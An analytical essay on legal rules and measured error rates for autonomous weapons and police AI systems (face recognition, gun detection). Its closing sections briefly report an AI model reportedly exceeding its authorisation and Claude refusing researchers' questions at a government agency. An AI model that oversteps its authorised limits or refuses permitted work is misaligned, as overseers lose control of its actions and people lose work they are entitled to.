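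Explanations can be of little use at the moment of attack. In Geneva, Singapore gave the example of an air defence weapon facing missiles that arrive within seconds, which leaves an operator no time to intervene or read why the system chose a target. A plausible explanation could even do harm by persuading an operator to trust a wrong label.

I think the reply is right about the operator but incomplete about everyone else. A claim of reliability always assumes certain conditions, even if they are unstated. Range tables hold for a particular gun and type of shell, and the gunner corrects for wind and temperature because he knows from physics that they matter and that the colour of the shell does not. The commander knows that the munition did well in clear weather in open country, but he has no comparable theory for judging whether the colour of the lorries matters.

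An explanation is therefore most valuable to the people who decide where the weapon may be used, such as the lawyer who reviews it. Britain similarly suggested in the debate that a system's performance should be explainable to those who make decisions about its development and use. After a common fault, an explanation also helps them work out which other conditions might trigger the fault.

### Questions that existing law leaves open

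The words "cannot be anticipated" leave it unclear who must be unable to anticipate the effects. The December text's list of measures refers to the people responsible for using the weapon, but the ban mentions nobody. The contractor's engineers may know that the classifier confuses covered lorries with army lorries, while the commander does not. If the engineers' knowledge is enough, the attack may fall outside the ban even though the commander who ordered it did not know what to expect. Canada suggested referring to effects that can "reasonably" be anticipated, which would introduce a familiar legal standard without settling whose knowledge counts.

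It is also unclear how the rule applies when there is no evidence either way. Suppose the commander launches the munition in a dust storm and nobody has tested it in one. On a strict reading, he broke the rule even if it hit only tanks, because he could not anticipate its effects. Another lawyer might ask whether he took feasible precautions and made a reasonable judgement with the information he had. Under that approach, an army could benefit from not having run the trial, unless the law also requires it to find out how the munition performs.

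Weapons that run the same software can all fail together, which raises a legal question that older weapons seldom did. Lawyers apply the rules on distinction and proportionality to an attack and ask what harm the attacker expected. If 100 commanders each launch one munition with a 1 per cent chance of error, each decision may be defensible. But if the munitions all fail together, there is also a 1 per cent chance that all 100 will hit civilians on the same day, and it may be that nobody has considered that risk. Someone at headquarters could consider it before issuing the software to every unit, but it is doubtful whether issuing software counts as an attack.

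Finally, governments disagree about how far the wording binds them. Türkiye, the United States and Israel have not joined Additional Protocol I. Türkiye accepted the September text on the understanding that it created no new duties and did not settle what customary law requires of every state. All three could agree in Geneva that states must not use weapons whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit, and still reach different conclusions about the contractor's munition in a dust storm.

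## What must police establish before they rely on a learned system?

The rules on force are stricter for police than for soldiers. In a war, soldiers may attack enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them, and the rule of proportionality protects civilians nearby but not the fighters themselves. Human rights law, which governs policing, protects the suspect as well. According to the ICRC, it requires police to use force only when absolutely necessary, as a last resort and proportionately. The United Nations' 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms add that police may shoot with intent to kill only when strictly unavoidable to protect life.

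An officer has to apply these rules to each person and keep applying them as the situation changes. If a man who has been waving a knife drops it and steps back, the officer may no longer have grounds to shoot. Police use learned systems mostly to check whether a face matches a photograph or whether an object looks like a gun. These systems do not judge whether an officer has grounds to shoot, but their results affect whom officers approach and whether they arrive with guns drawn.

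### Reviews before use

Human rights treaties contain no equivalent of Article 36. Under United Nations guidance from 2020, states should test less-lethal weapons, such as batons, tear gas and electric-shock devices, and check that they are legal before police use them. The guidance is not binding, and a facial-recognition camera is not a weapon, even if its alerts lead officers to draw their weapons.

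The European Union's AI Act classes several kinds of police AI system as high-risk, including most that identify people from a distance by their faces. Suppliers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for possible bias and tell users how accurate the systems are. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027. A separate rule, in force since February 2025, bans police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding abducted people or suspects in serious crimes. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. A camera that detects guns without identifying anyone may not count as high-risk.

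Britain has left the EU, so its police answer to domestic law. Before a police force uses a system that poses a high risk to people's rights, it must write a data-protection impact assessment, which describes the risks and how the force will address them. As a public body, it must also have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. The leading case on what these duties require for a learned system is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

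### Face recognition in South Wales

South Wales Police began trials of live face recognition in 2017. The force mounted cameras on vehicles and poles and ran the pictures through NeoFace Watch, a program from the Japanese company NEC. The program converts each face into a set of numbers and compares them with the numbers for every photograph on a watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and a score above a chosen threshold triggers an alert. If an officer who looks at the two pictures thinks they show the same person, officers nearby may question, search or arrest that person.

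The force used the system about 50 times in two years and may have scanned 500,000 faces, nearly all of people not suspected of anything. On 21 December 2017 it used the system from a van parked in a Cardiff shopping street to compare faces with watchlists of 919 people. Of the ten possible matches, eight were correct and led to two arrests. The other two were wrong, and officers took no action over one of them.

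Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was in the street that day and took the force to court. He lost at first but won on appeal on three grounds. The Court of Appeal held that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also held that the force's data-protection assessment was defective because it had not addressed this problem, and that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

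Bridges did not claim that the software was biased, and the Court of Appeal did not find that it was. The lower court had treated the lack of evidence of bias as a reason to reject his argument. The Court of Appeal said this reasoning was backwards, because the duty is meant to make public bodies look for such evidence.

One of the force's constables, Dominic Edgell, had reviewed 290 alerts from 2017 and 2018, of which 82 were correct and 208 false. About 98 per cent of the people in each group were White, so he saw no sign of racial bias. But he did not know who had passed the cameras without triggering an alert, because the system deleted their data at once. About 3 of the 208 false alerts involved people who were not White. If such people made up 5 per cent of the crowd, the system was less than a third as likely to raise a false alert about them as about White people, but if they made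 up 0.5 per cent, it was about three times as likely.

Edgell's figures for women were harder to dismiss. False alerts made up 82 per cent of alerts for women, compared with 66 per cent for men. Many of the false alerts for women were matches with just two people on the watchlist. Both were "lambs", the supplier's term for people whose faces are so ordinary that they resemble many others.

NEC's training data might have helped to explain the errors, but the company would not disclose the data's exact make-up, size or sources, which it considered commercially sensitive. Paul Roberts, who worked for NEC, said the data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnic groups. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that this was not enough to rule out bias and that someone would need to examine the data's make-up thoroughly.

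The judges did not decide which expert was right. They accepted that the supplier's secrecy might be understandable, but held that the force could not hand its legal duty to the supplier. The force had never checked for bias itself or asked anyone independent to do so. An officer looked at every match before anyone acted on it, but the judges held that this was not enough. People also make mistakes about faces, and the force could not learn from the officer's check whether the software made more mistakes with some groups than others.

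Jain was right that the supplier's description proved little, but the full dataset would not have settled the question either. Balanced data do not guarantee equal error rates, and two models trained on the same data can fail on different pictures. A police force can learn more by testing the finished system on people from each group, which does not require the supplier's training data. Such testing is consistent with the judgment, in which the court complained about the lack of any check, "directly or by way of independent verification".

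Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, welcomed the ruling as guidance on what public bodies must do to find and address discrimination by algorithms. But the equality duty concerns how a public body reaches its decision, so a force that has measured unequal error rates and considered them properly might still decide to use the system. The court also required only reasonable steps, and the only remedy it granted was a declaration that the force had broken the law.

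### Testing the cameras on a real crowd

Two years after the judgment, South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police had the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, test a newer version of the software. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports that the laboratory recruited about 400 people, mostly actors and extras, and some police cadets. The recruits walked repeatedly past the cameras during five real police operations in London and Cardiff, and staff scanned a badge each time. Afterwards, the researchers ran the recorded video against photographs of the recruits, to see how often the system recognised them, and against 178,000 police photographs of other people, to see how often it mistook a recruit for someone else.

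At the software's default threshold of 0.60, and with some adjustment of its other settings, the system recognised the recruits on 89 per cent of their walks. It also produced 12 false alerts in 4,000 walks, or 0.30 per cent. A police watchlist is much shorter than 178,000 photographs, which reduces the chance of a false alert. If each comparison has a small chance q of a false match, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match on a list of N photographs is:

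1 − (1 − q)ᴺ ≈ N · q

The chance of a false alert is therefore 17.8 times smaller with 10,000 photographs on the list than with 178,000, or 0.017 per cent (about 1 in 6,000). An earlier version of the software raised about 1 false alert per 1,000 people with lists of 2,000 to 4,000 photographs, so the newer version made roughly 20 times fewer errors per comparison.

All 12 false alerts came from seven people. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 3,000. Three of the seven were Black, four were Asian and none was White, although White recruits made 45 per cent of the walks. Mansfield reports that this imbalance was not statistically significant. But if the system were equally likely to make a mistake about anyone, all seven would be Black or Asian only about 1.5 per cent of the time (0.55⁷). That figure somewhat exaggerates the evidence, because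 it uses a grouping chosen after seeing the result. Even so, seven people are too few to show that the system treats the groups equally.

The difference was clear at a lower threshold of 0.56, where false alerts involved 22 Black recruits, 8 Asian recruits and 3 White recruits. Mansfield therefore recommends a threshold of 0.60 or above where possible.

Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), a police summary of the study, stressed that at some settings the groups did not differ significantly. Big Brother Watch (2023), a campaign group, said the study confirmed significant race and sex biases, which police could reduce by choosing the right settings. Each account fits the results at different thresholds, except that the study found no significant difference between the sexes in how often the system recognised people.

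Accuracy also depended on the conditions of each operation. On the most crowded day, the system recognised 91 per cent of taller recruits but only 77 per cent of those under 170 centimetres, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of them. In Cardiff, the cameras failed in extreme heat, and the team hurriedly replaced them without making the usual adjustments. With the new cameras, the system recognised far fewer people until the researchers changed the software settings and reran the recording. Police could not rescan the same crowd in a live operation. The recruits had also agreed not to look down at their phones, and police cannot expect that cooperation from someone they want to arrest.

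### Ten false alerts for nine correct ones

The share of alerts that are correct depends on how many people in the crowd are on the watchlist, just as the munition's share of mistaken attacks depended on the traffic. Suppose police scan 60,000 people on a busy day and ten of them are on the watchlist. The system finds 0.89 × 10, or about nine, of the ten. At a false-alert rate of 1 in 6,000, it also raises 59,990 / 6,000, or about ten, false alerts. Slightly more than half of the alerts are therefore false, even though the system wrongly flags very few of the people who are not on the list.

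To judge how far to trust an alert, a police force needs both the laboratory's error rates and an estimate of how many listed people are likely to pass the cameras. If only two pass, there will be about ten false alerts for two correct ones. If 100 pass, 90 per cent of the alerts will be correct.

It can change the balance by moving the threshold. The table applies the NPL's results to the same crowd of 60,000 with ten listed people. It uses the researchers' first settings, before they made the adjustment that raised recognition to 89 per cent.

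| Threshold | Listed people recognised | Correct alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 9 | 39 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 9 | 16 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 8 or 9 | 8 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 8 | fewer than 3 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 8 | fewer than 3 |

Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.64 seems worthwhile, since it loses less than one wanted person and removes most of the false alerts, but the false-alert figure in the last row is uncertain. The system raised no false alerts at 0.64 in 4,000 walks, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/4,000. Dividing by 17.8 for the shorter watchlist gives 0.004 per cent, the limit used in the table. But the same 400 people made all the walks, and a person who resembles someone on the list may well cause an alert every time. If each person counts as only one trial, the limit is ten times higher, and there could be as many as 25 false alerts.

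An officer compares the pictures before stopping anyone, so a false alert may not lead to a wrongful stop. If officers reject eight of ten false alerts, police will wrongly stop two people. The NPL study did not test how well officers make this comparison. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion. They also confuse people who look alike, and a false alert picks out someone who looks like the person in the photograph.

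### The national database search

British police also search for faces after a crime. An officer compares a picture from, say, a shop's security camera with some 19 million photographs of people taken at police stations. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the program behind this search, made by Cognitec, on photographs of the same 400 or so recruits and about 180,000 police photographs.

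In nearly 4,000 searches, the person in the picture was not in the test database, so any match was false. The table shows how often these searches returned at least one false match at each of three thresholds. The last column shows how often the program, at the highest threshold, found people who were in the database.

| Person in the picture | False match at 0.75 | False match at 0.80 | False match at 0.90 | Correct match at 0.90 |
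|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0% | 97.9% |
| Black | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0% | 86.9% |
| Black men | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 83.0% |
| Black women | 38.5% | 9.9% | 0% | 90.1% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black women was about 25 times the rate for Black men, so a single figure for Black people would have hidden most of the problem. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false match in the test, but the program then missed 8 per cent of all the people it should have found, and 13 per cent of the Black people it should have found.

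In this kind of search, a false match harms someone other than the person in the picture. The burglar on the security video is still unidentified, and police may suspect somebody whose photograph they took years ago. Most false matches come from the same group as the person in the picture, so Black women with a photograph on file run a higher risk than White men. The real database is about 100 times as large as the test database, so false matches at a given threshold should be more common there. The increase will vary between groups because it depends on how many people from each are on file.

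The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that at the threshold police use, the program finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches where that person is in the database. It does not say what that threshold is. Of the thresholds the NPL tested, only those of 0.80 and below reached 99 per cent, which suggests that police were using one at which the differences in the table were large. The Home Office acknowledges that in "a limited set of circumstances" the search was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups.

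The Home Office replies that a match is only a lead. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigator checks them again, and police must find other evidence before they act. Police reissued their training and guidance. The department asked the police inspectorate for an inspection and bought a replacement program that was due for trials in early 2026. It also says of the replacement that "No decisions will be made by the algorithm."

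These checks should prevent many wrongful arrests. But police run about 25,000 searches a month, and nobody can look through 19 million photographs, so the program determines which faces the operator sees. An operator who correctly rejects most of the false matches will still spend more time examining Black women who have nothing to do with the crime.

The Home Office says the replacement can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. That is encouraging, but a smaller test is less likely to find a significant difference. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, so a poor system can pass because too few people took part. At a setting of 0.85, for example, Cognitec's program returned a false match for 1.2 per cent of Black women and no White people, and the NPL considered the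 overall variation too small to assess as significant. Police would learn more from evidence that the difference is within a set limit, such as no group's error rate being more than twice another's.

According to the Court of Appeal, a public body must meet the equality duty before it adopts a policy and continue to meet it afterwards. Police added face recognition to the national database in 2013 and upgraded it in 2021, a year after *Bridges*. The Home Office commissioned the independent test in the winter of 2023 and published the results in December 2025.

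### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

The public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, use a program called Omnilert to watch their security cameras for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it raised an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil who was sitting outside Kenwood High School with a bag of crisps. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* quotes him as saying that about eight police cars arrived and that officers pointed guns at him, told him to kneel and handcuffed him.

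Several people had looked at the image before that. Omnilert's own monitoring team saw it first, a company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner. Because it closely resembled a gun, they "verified" it and passed it to the school system within seconds. The rest of the timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police:

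| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety managers and a police liaison official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The head teacher reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local station |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The human check correctly cancelled the alert within two minutes, but police arrived 17 minutes after that because the head teacher had not seen the cancellation. According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education found that the head had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the picture of the pupil's hand, and that anyone doing so could easily overlook the later cancellation message. Fifteen people had received the alert, including ten in the police department.

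The report also became more alarming as people passed it on. The software had found an object with some features of a gun, and the reviewers had decided it was not one. But the officers who drove to the school were responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon". An officer who hears that has much more reason to draw a gun than one who knows that a computer raised the alert and that three people have already rejected it.

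He might also have wanted to know how often such alerts turn out to be serious. Omnilert had sent the schools thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police. Guns are so rare in schools that most alerts will be false even if the program seldom misjudges a picture. If it checks one picture a second from each of 7,000 cameras for ten hours a day, it makes 252 million checks daily. One mistake in every 100 million would still produce two or three false alerts a day.

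The Baltimore Banner reported that both Omnilert and the school system said the technology had worked as intended. That is a reasonable claim, because the program is supposed to flag anything that might be a gun and leave the decision to people. But those people then have to handle a steady stream of false alerts without forwarding any to armed officers. County police also defended their actions, according to WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*, and released video of the incident.

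Omnilert blamed the mistake on the light, the colours of the bag and the way the pupil held it. The inspector general instead concluded that the program had reacted to the position and angle of his hand, not to the bag. A school could hardly have predicted a mistake that the supplier and the investigator explain differently even after examining it.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes race played a part. The inspector general found no bias because the software detects objects and does not use a person's race or sex. That reasoning would probably not have satisfied the judges in *Bridges*. Face-recognition programs can make more mistakes about Black women even without data on anyone's race, and a gun detector could perform differently if, for example, a dark object is harder to make out against dark skin. To check this, someone would have to film people from different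 groups holding the same harmless objects and compare the false alerts. Davis also asks whether the head would have called the police about White pupils, which no test of the software could show.

Investigators found no attendance records confirming that staff had received the original training in person. The schools have promised yearly reminders about the procedure, and the inspector general recommended training twice a year and a review of how many people receive alerts. The incident suggests that before relying on such a system, a school or police force could send a false alert through the whole chain, cancel it, and check whether the cancellation reaches everyone who received the alert. Measuring the software's accuracy would not have exposed this fault.

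### Robots that use force

In 2016, Dallas police used a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot to deliver explosives that killed a gunman who had shot five officers dead. In 2022, San Francisco's governing board voted to let police use robots for lethal force in extreme cases, but reversed the decision a week later after protests. The same year, the company Axon proposed drones with electric-shock weapons to stop school shootings, and paused the project after most of its ethics board resigned. In each case, the plan was for a person to operate the machine and decide when to use force.

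An autonomous police weapon would decide whether to use force based on data from its sensors. The ICRC warns that if states develop autonomous weapons to attack people in war, police and other security forces may start using them too. It considers that such use would likely be incompatible with human rights law, which requires force to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort.

Even if a robot were meant to fire only at someone who is shooting into a crowd, when any officer would be justified in doing the same, its developers would have to train it to recognise that situation. Most of the relevant facts aren't visible in a picture of a person with a gun. He may be an off-duty officer or a shop owner who has just disarmed the attacker. He may be about to surrender, or officers may be able to evacuate everyone and wait. Developers can't define "force is necessary" as a pattern in camera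 images any more than they can define "is a civilian", and they would have few real examples from which to train a system or measure its errors.

The better argument for police robots is that they do not need to defend themselves. Officers sometimes shoot because they fear for their lives, but a robot that can be stabbed or shot without endangering anyone could keep talking to a suspect for hours. A remote-controlled robot has the same advantage because its operator is also out of danger.

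## Which limits on use make up for what cannot be foreseen?

A police robot that can safely wait gives people time to find out whether a suspect is dangerous. Armies can also use a weapon in ways that reduce the damage from a mistake, or give someone a chance to catch it, without knowing in advance what the mistake will be. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) treats foreseeing a weapon's effects and limiting them as separate conditions for lawful use, but limiting the effects can make them easier to foresee. For example, a commander who doesn't know which vehicles a munition will attack may still be able to send it somewhere without civilian vehicles.

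### Limits on number, time and area

The December 2025 text from the Geneva expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) lists four limits on use: the types of targets, the duration of the operation, its area, and the number of engagements (separate attacks) the weapon can carry out on its own.

Suppose the munition attacks the wrong vehicle in 1.1 per cent of engagements, the rate in the earlier example with dust storms. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in n engagements is:

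1 − (1 − 0.011)ⁿ

If the munition's errors had been independent, the chance of at least one would have been about 5 per cent over five engagements and 67 per cent over 100. But the munition in the example was wrong in 20 per cent of engagements during dust storms, which made up 5 per cent of cases, and in 0.1 per cent otherwise. A mission that takes place entirely in one kind of weather will therefore have either very few errors or many.

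| Engagements | Chance of a mistake if errors are independent | Chance of a mistake if the weather stays the same | Average number of mistakes in a dust storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 4% | 1 |
| 20 | 20% | 7% | 4 |
| 100 | 67% | 14% | 20 |

A cap on the number of attacks a munition can make limits how many wrong targets it can hit, even if everything the contractor believes about its classifier is false. A munition capped at five attacks cannot hit more than five wrong vehicles.

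The army loses this benefit if it launches 20 such munitions one after another without using the pauses to look for mistakes. Suppose inspectors examine the wrecks after every five engagements, and the army stops if they find a civilian vehicle. In a dust storm, 67 per cent of these batches contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.8⁵), so the army will stop after 1.5 batches on average, having hit about 1.5 wrong vehicles instead of 20. In other weather only one batch in 200 contains a mistake, so the inspections seldom interrupt a mission. This works even if the inspectors don't know that dust is the problem, but they have to reach the wrecks, and the enemy can drive away while they look.

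Limits on area and time let a commander rely on what he can see before launching. Suppose a drone shows him a stretch of road with no civilian vehicles on it, and one enters every two hours on average, at random times. The chance that at least one enters within t minutes is:

1 − e^(−t/120)

The chance of encountering a civilian vehicle is 8 per cent for a 10-minute flight and 28 per cent for a 40-minute one. Even a munition that attacked every vehicle it encountered would therefore have at most an 8 per cent chance of hitting a civilian one in ten minutes. But this calculation assumes that traffic stays the same, and the first strike may bring ambulances or send families onto the road.

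These limits make autonomous weapons less useful militarily. Boulanin and colleagues note that such weapons can operate where the enemy has cut communications and can react faster than people, which makes them attractive for hunting moving targets. If a scout saw a missile launcher ten minutes ago and it can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction, it could now be anywhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometres. A munition confined to 4 square kilometres could search only about 3 per cent of that circle. Knowing the roads would narrow the search, but the commander would still want the munition to cover a much larger area than it would need for a column he can already see.

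### Why tanks but not lorries?

The ICRC wants autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, because a tank that is a lawful target at launch will almost certainly still be one 40 minutes later. A bus carrying troops is much more likely to become a civilian object before the weapon strikes.

Tanks are also harder to confuse with civilian traffic. In the invented trials from the weapons review, the munition attacked 10 of every 1,000 civilian vehicles in a town, and civilians accounted for 23 per cent of its attacks. Suppose the contractor restricts it to tanks, which make up a tenth of the military vehicles, and it then attacks only 1 civilian vehicle in 10,000 while still attacking half the tanks. There are now 150 civilian vehicles for every permitted target, but the civilian share of attacks falls to:

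0.0001 × 150 / (0.0001 × 150 + 0.50) = 0.029

That is about 3 per cent. To get this improvement, the army gives up nine-tenths of its possible targets, including lorries full of ammunition and pickups with machine guns. It could still attack those targets using weapons that a person aims. But an enemy who fights mostly from civilian vehicles would have little to fear from the munition, and other enemies would have a reason to do the same.

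The ICRC would not allow autonomous weapons to target people. It has difficulty imagining realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians, or fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering. A soldier may surrender after the commander has launched the weapon, and a classifier might have to recognise the surrender from a small change in posture. Earlier drafts of the Geneva text allowed autonomous weapons to target only military objects, but the July 2026 draft report left out this restriction, and the ICRC asked governments to restore it.

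### Keeping the limits fixed

Limits on a weapon are much less useful if the weapon can loosen them itself. If the munition finds no tanks, it should land or disarm itself rather than look for lorries. With such a rule, which the December text includes, the army will occasionally waste a flight.

If the army also freezes the classifier, its trials remain evidence about the weapon it is using. But the enemy may discover a disguise that fools the classifier. If it takes three weeks to collect pictures and to retrain, test and review a new version, the disguise will work for three weeks. A munition that learned in use might adapt within a day, though the enemy could also teach it to make mistakes.

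A separate, hand-written program can enforce the limits more reliably than an instruction to a learned system, which may exceed its authorisation, as GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly did. But the program needs the munition's location, and an enemy may be able to jam or falsify satellite navigation signals.

### Switching a weapon off

The December text asks states to make sure that they can deactivate autonomous weapons in time, or that the weapons destroy or disable themselves. Deactivation usually comes too late for the first mistake, because someone has to notice it. The average number of mistakes before the weapons stop is roughly:

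errors per engagement × engagements per minute × minutes until shutdown

If munitions make one attack a minute during a dust storm and 20 per cent of attacks hit the wrong vehicle, they will hit about three wrong vehicles in the 15 minutes headquarters needs to see the problem and stop them. Shortening that delay to five minutes reduces the number to about one, whatever is causing the errors.

A remote shutdown depends on a radio link, which the enemy can jam. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that autonomy is most valuable in conditions where no person can act as a fail-safe, such as lost communications. A timer that disarms the munition after ten minutes needs no radio, but it cannot respond to a mistake in the second minute. An army that uses both safeguards has to accept that some weapons will shut down just before they find a target.

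The text also calls for ways to investigate and report incidents that may have broken humanitarian law. An army would learn faster if it also recorded errors that hurt no one, such as an attack on an empty civilian car or a strike that an operator cancelled. These probably happen more often than fatal errors, so the army would notice a change in the weapon's behaviour sooner.

### What can a person's approval add?

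An army could require a person to approve each target instead of letting the munition attack on its own. Boulanin and colleagues describe two readings of humanitarian law on this point. Under one, the law regulates only the effects of military action, so armies may use any mix of people and machines that avoids unlawful effects. Under the other, people must also make certain judgements themselves. On either reading, it matters whether approval prevents mistakes.

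Human review can make up for unforeseen errors only if the reviewer has some way to discover them. An analyst looking at the same photograph as the classifier may see that a "military vehicle" is really a bus, but not that an army lorry is carrying wounded soldiers. To find that out, she needs other evidence, such as a second camera or a report from troops nearby. She should also know when the classifier tends to fail, have enough time to check, and be free to say no.

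Suppose the classifier marks 1,000 vehicles as targets and is wrong about 11 of them. A careful analyst who rejects 80 per cent of the wrong marks and 5 per cent of the correct ones will leave about two mistakes and discard about 49 real targets. A hurried analyst who rejects only 10 per cent of the wrong marks will leave about ten mistakes. The careful check takes 167 hours at ten minutes per vehicle, while the hurried one takes less than six hours at 20 seconds per vehicle.

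Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people change their minds when a machine disagrees with them. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They estimated that after AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answer 20 per cent of the time, those with a moderate background 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. A moderate background may therefore make people more willing to rely on AI, but these figures also include people who corrected a wrong answer.

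*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a later study of how often people followed wrong AI advice. In 2025, the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first study. When the advice was wrong and the aircraft was visible enough to check, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the others about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. Military training may explain the difference, though the researchers say they cannot prove it.

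The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make distrust a bigger problem than excessive trust. That figure looks too high, because the analysis seems to count people who had already given the right answer, and so had nothing to change, as rejecting the advice. It covers 516 cadet trials, close to the 524 expected from all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9).

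The advice in these experiments was wrong about half the time, far more often than an army would accept. A more accurate system might make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these mistakes with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has approved 500 correct labels in a row has had little practice at finding an error.

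### Approval in combat

In 2003, people approved mistakes made by the Patriot air defence system, which did not use machine learning. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), it identified aircraft and missiles from information such as their speed, location and electronic signals. It was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the Iraq war that year. In two of them it misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. Patriot attacks only things in the air, but this limit did not protect friendly aircraft, which are as military as hostile ones.

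In some of the incidents, the Patriot system was in semi-automatic mode and attacked only after a person confirmed. The army's guidance treated automatic operation as normal, its training relied on rote drills, and Patriot had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. Operators had learned to react quickly and trust the system. In 2005, a review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, found that both human and machine failures had contributed to the incidents.

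The US Navy emphasized human judgement more with Aegis, a similar system for warships. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, which was already fighting Iranian ships, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, while the crew reported a descending military one. Human approval can therefore add errors as well as remove them, especially under stress.

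Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risks of military AI come from how people use it rather than from the technology itself. The Patriot case supports this only in part. Better training might have led the operators to question what they saw, but if the system had identified the aircraft correctly, they would have had no mistake to approve.

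In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that approval had become almost meaningless in Israel's use of Lavender, a system that marks people as suspected members of armed groups. +972's *‘Lavender’* cites sources who said that the army relied on the system almost completely in the first weeks of the war in Gaza, and that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. An extract in Longreads (2024) quotes a source who spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure the person was male. Officers did not have to examine the intelligence behind each mark.

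Suppose that one in ten of the 37,000 marks was wrong. The list would then include 3,700 people by mistake, and checking their sex would identify only the women among them. Twenty analysts working ten hours a day would need about three months to spend half an hour on the evidence for each person on the list. At 20 seconds per person, they would need about a day.

Accounts of what happened differ. In a footnote to their West Point study, Kahn and colleagues say that early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they say that the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, the most important human decision was the choice of those levels, which affected thousands of people at once. Analysts could not have made a level safer by carefully checking that each name met it.

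### When the supplier sets the limit

A company can also restrict what armies do with its product. Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, allowed many national security uses but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to include the term "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 26 February, Anthropic refused to accept such a term. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

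Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, and that domestic mass surveillance would violate fundamental rights. Hegseth argued that the company's restrictions could compromise military operations (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). For instance, a model might shut down unexpectedly during an operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained more broadly in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out using its AI to manage battles or develop weapons, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

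Anthropic and the Pentagon both worried about what a learned system would do in conditions that nobody could fully test. Anthropic feared that it would attack when it should not. The Pentagon feared that it would refuse when it should act, and had some evidence for this. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version after deployment.

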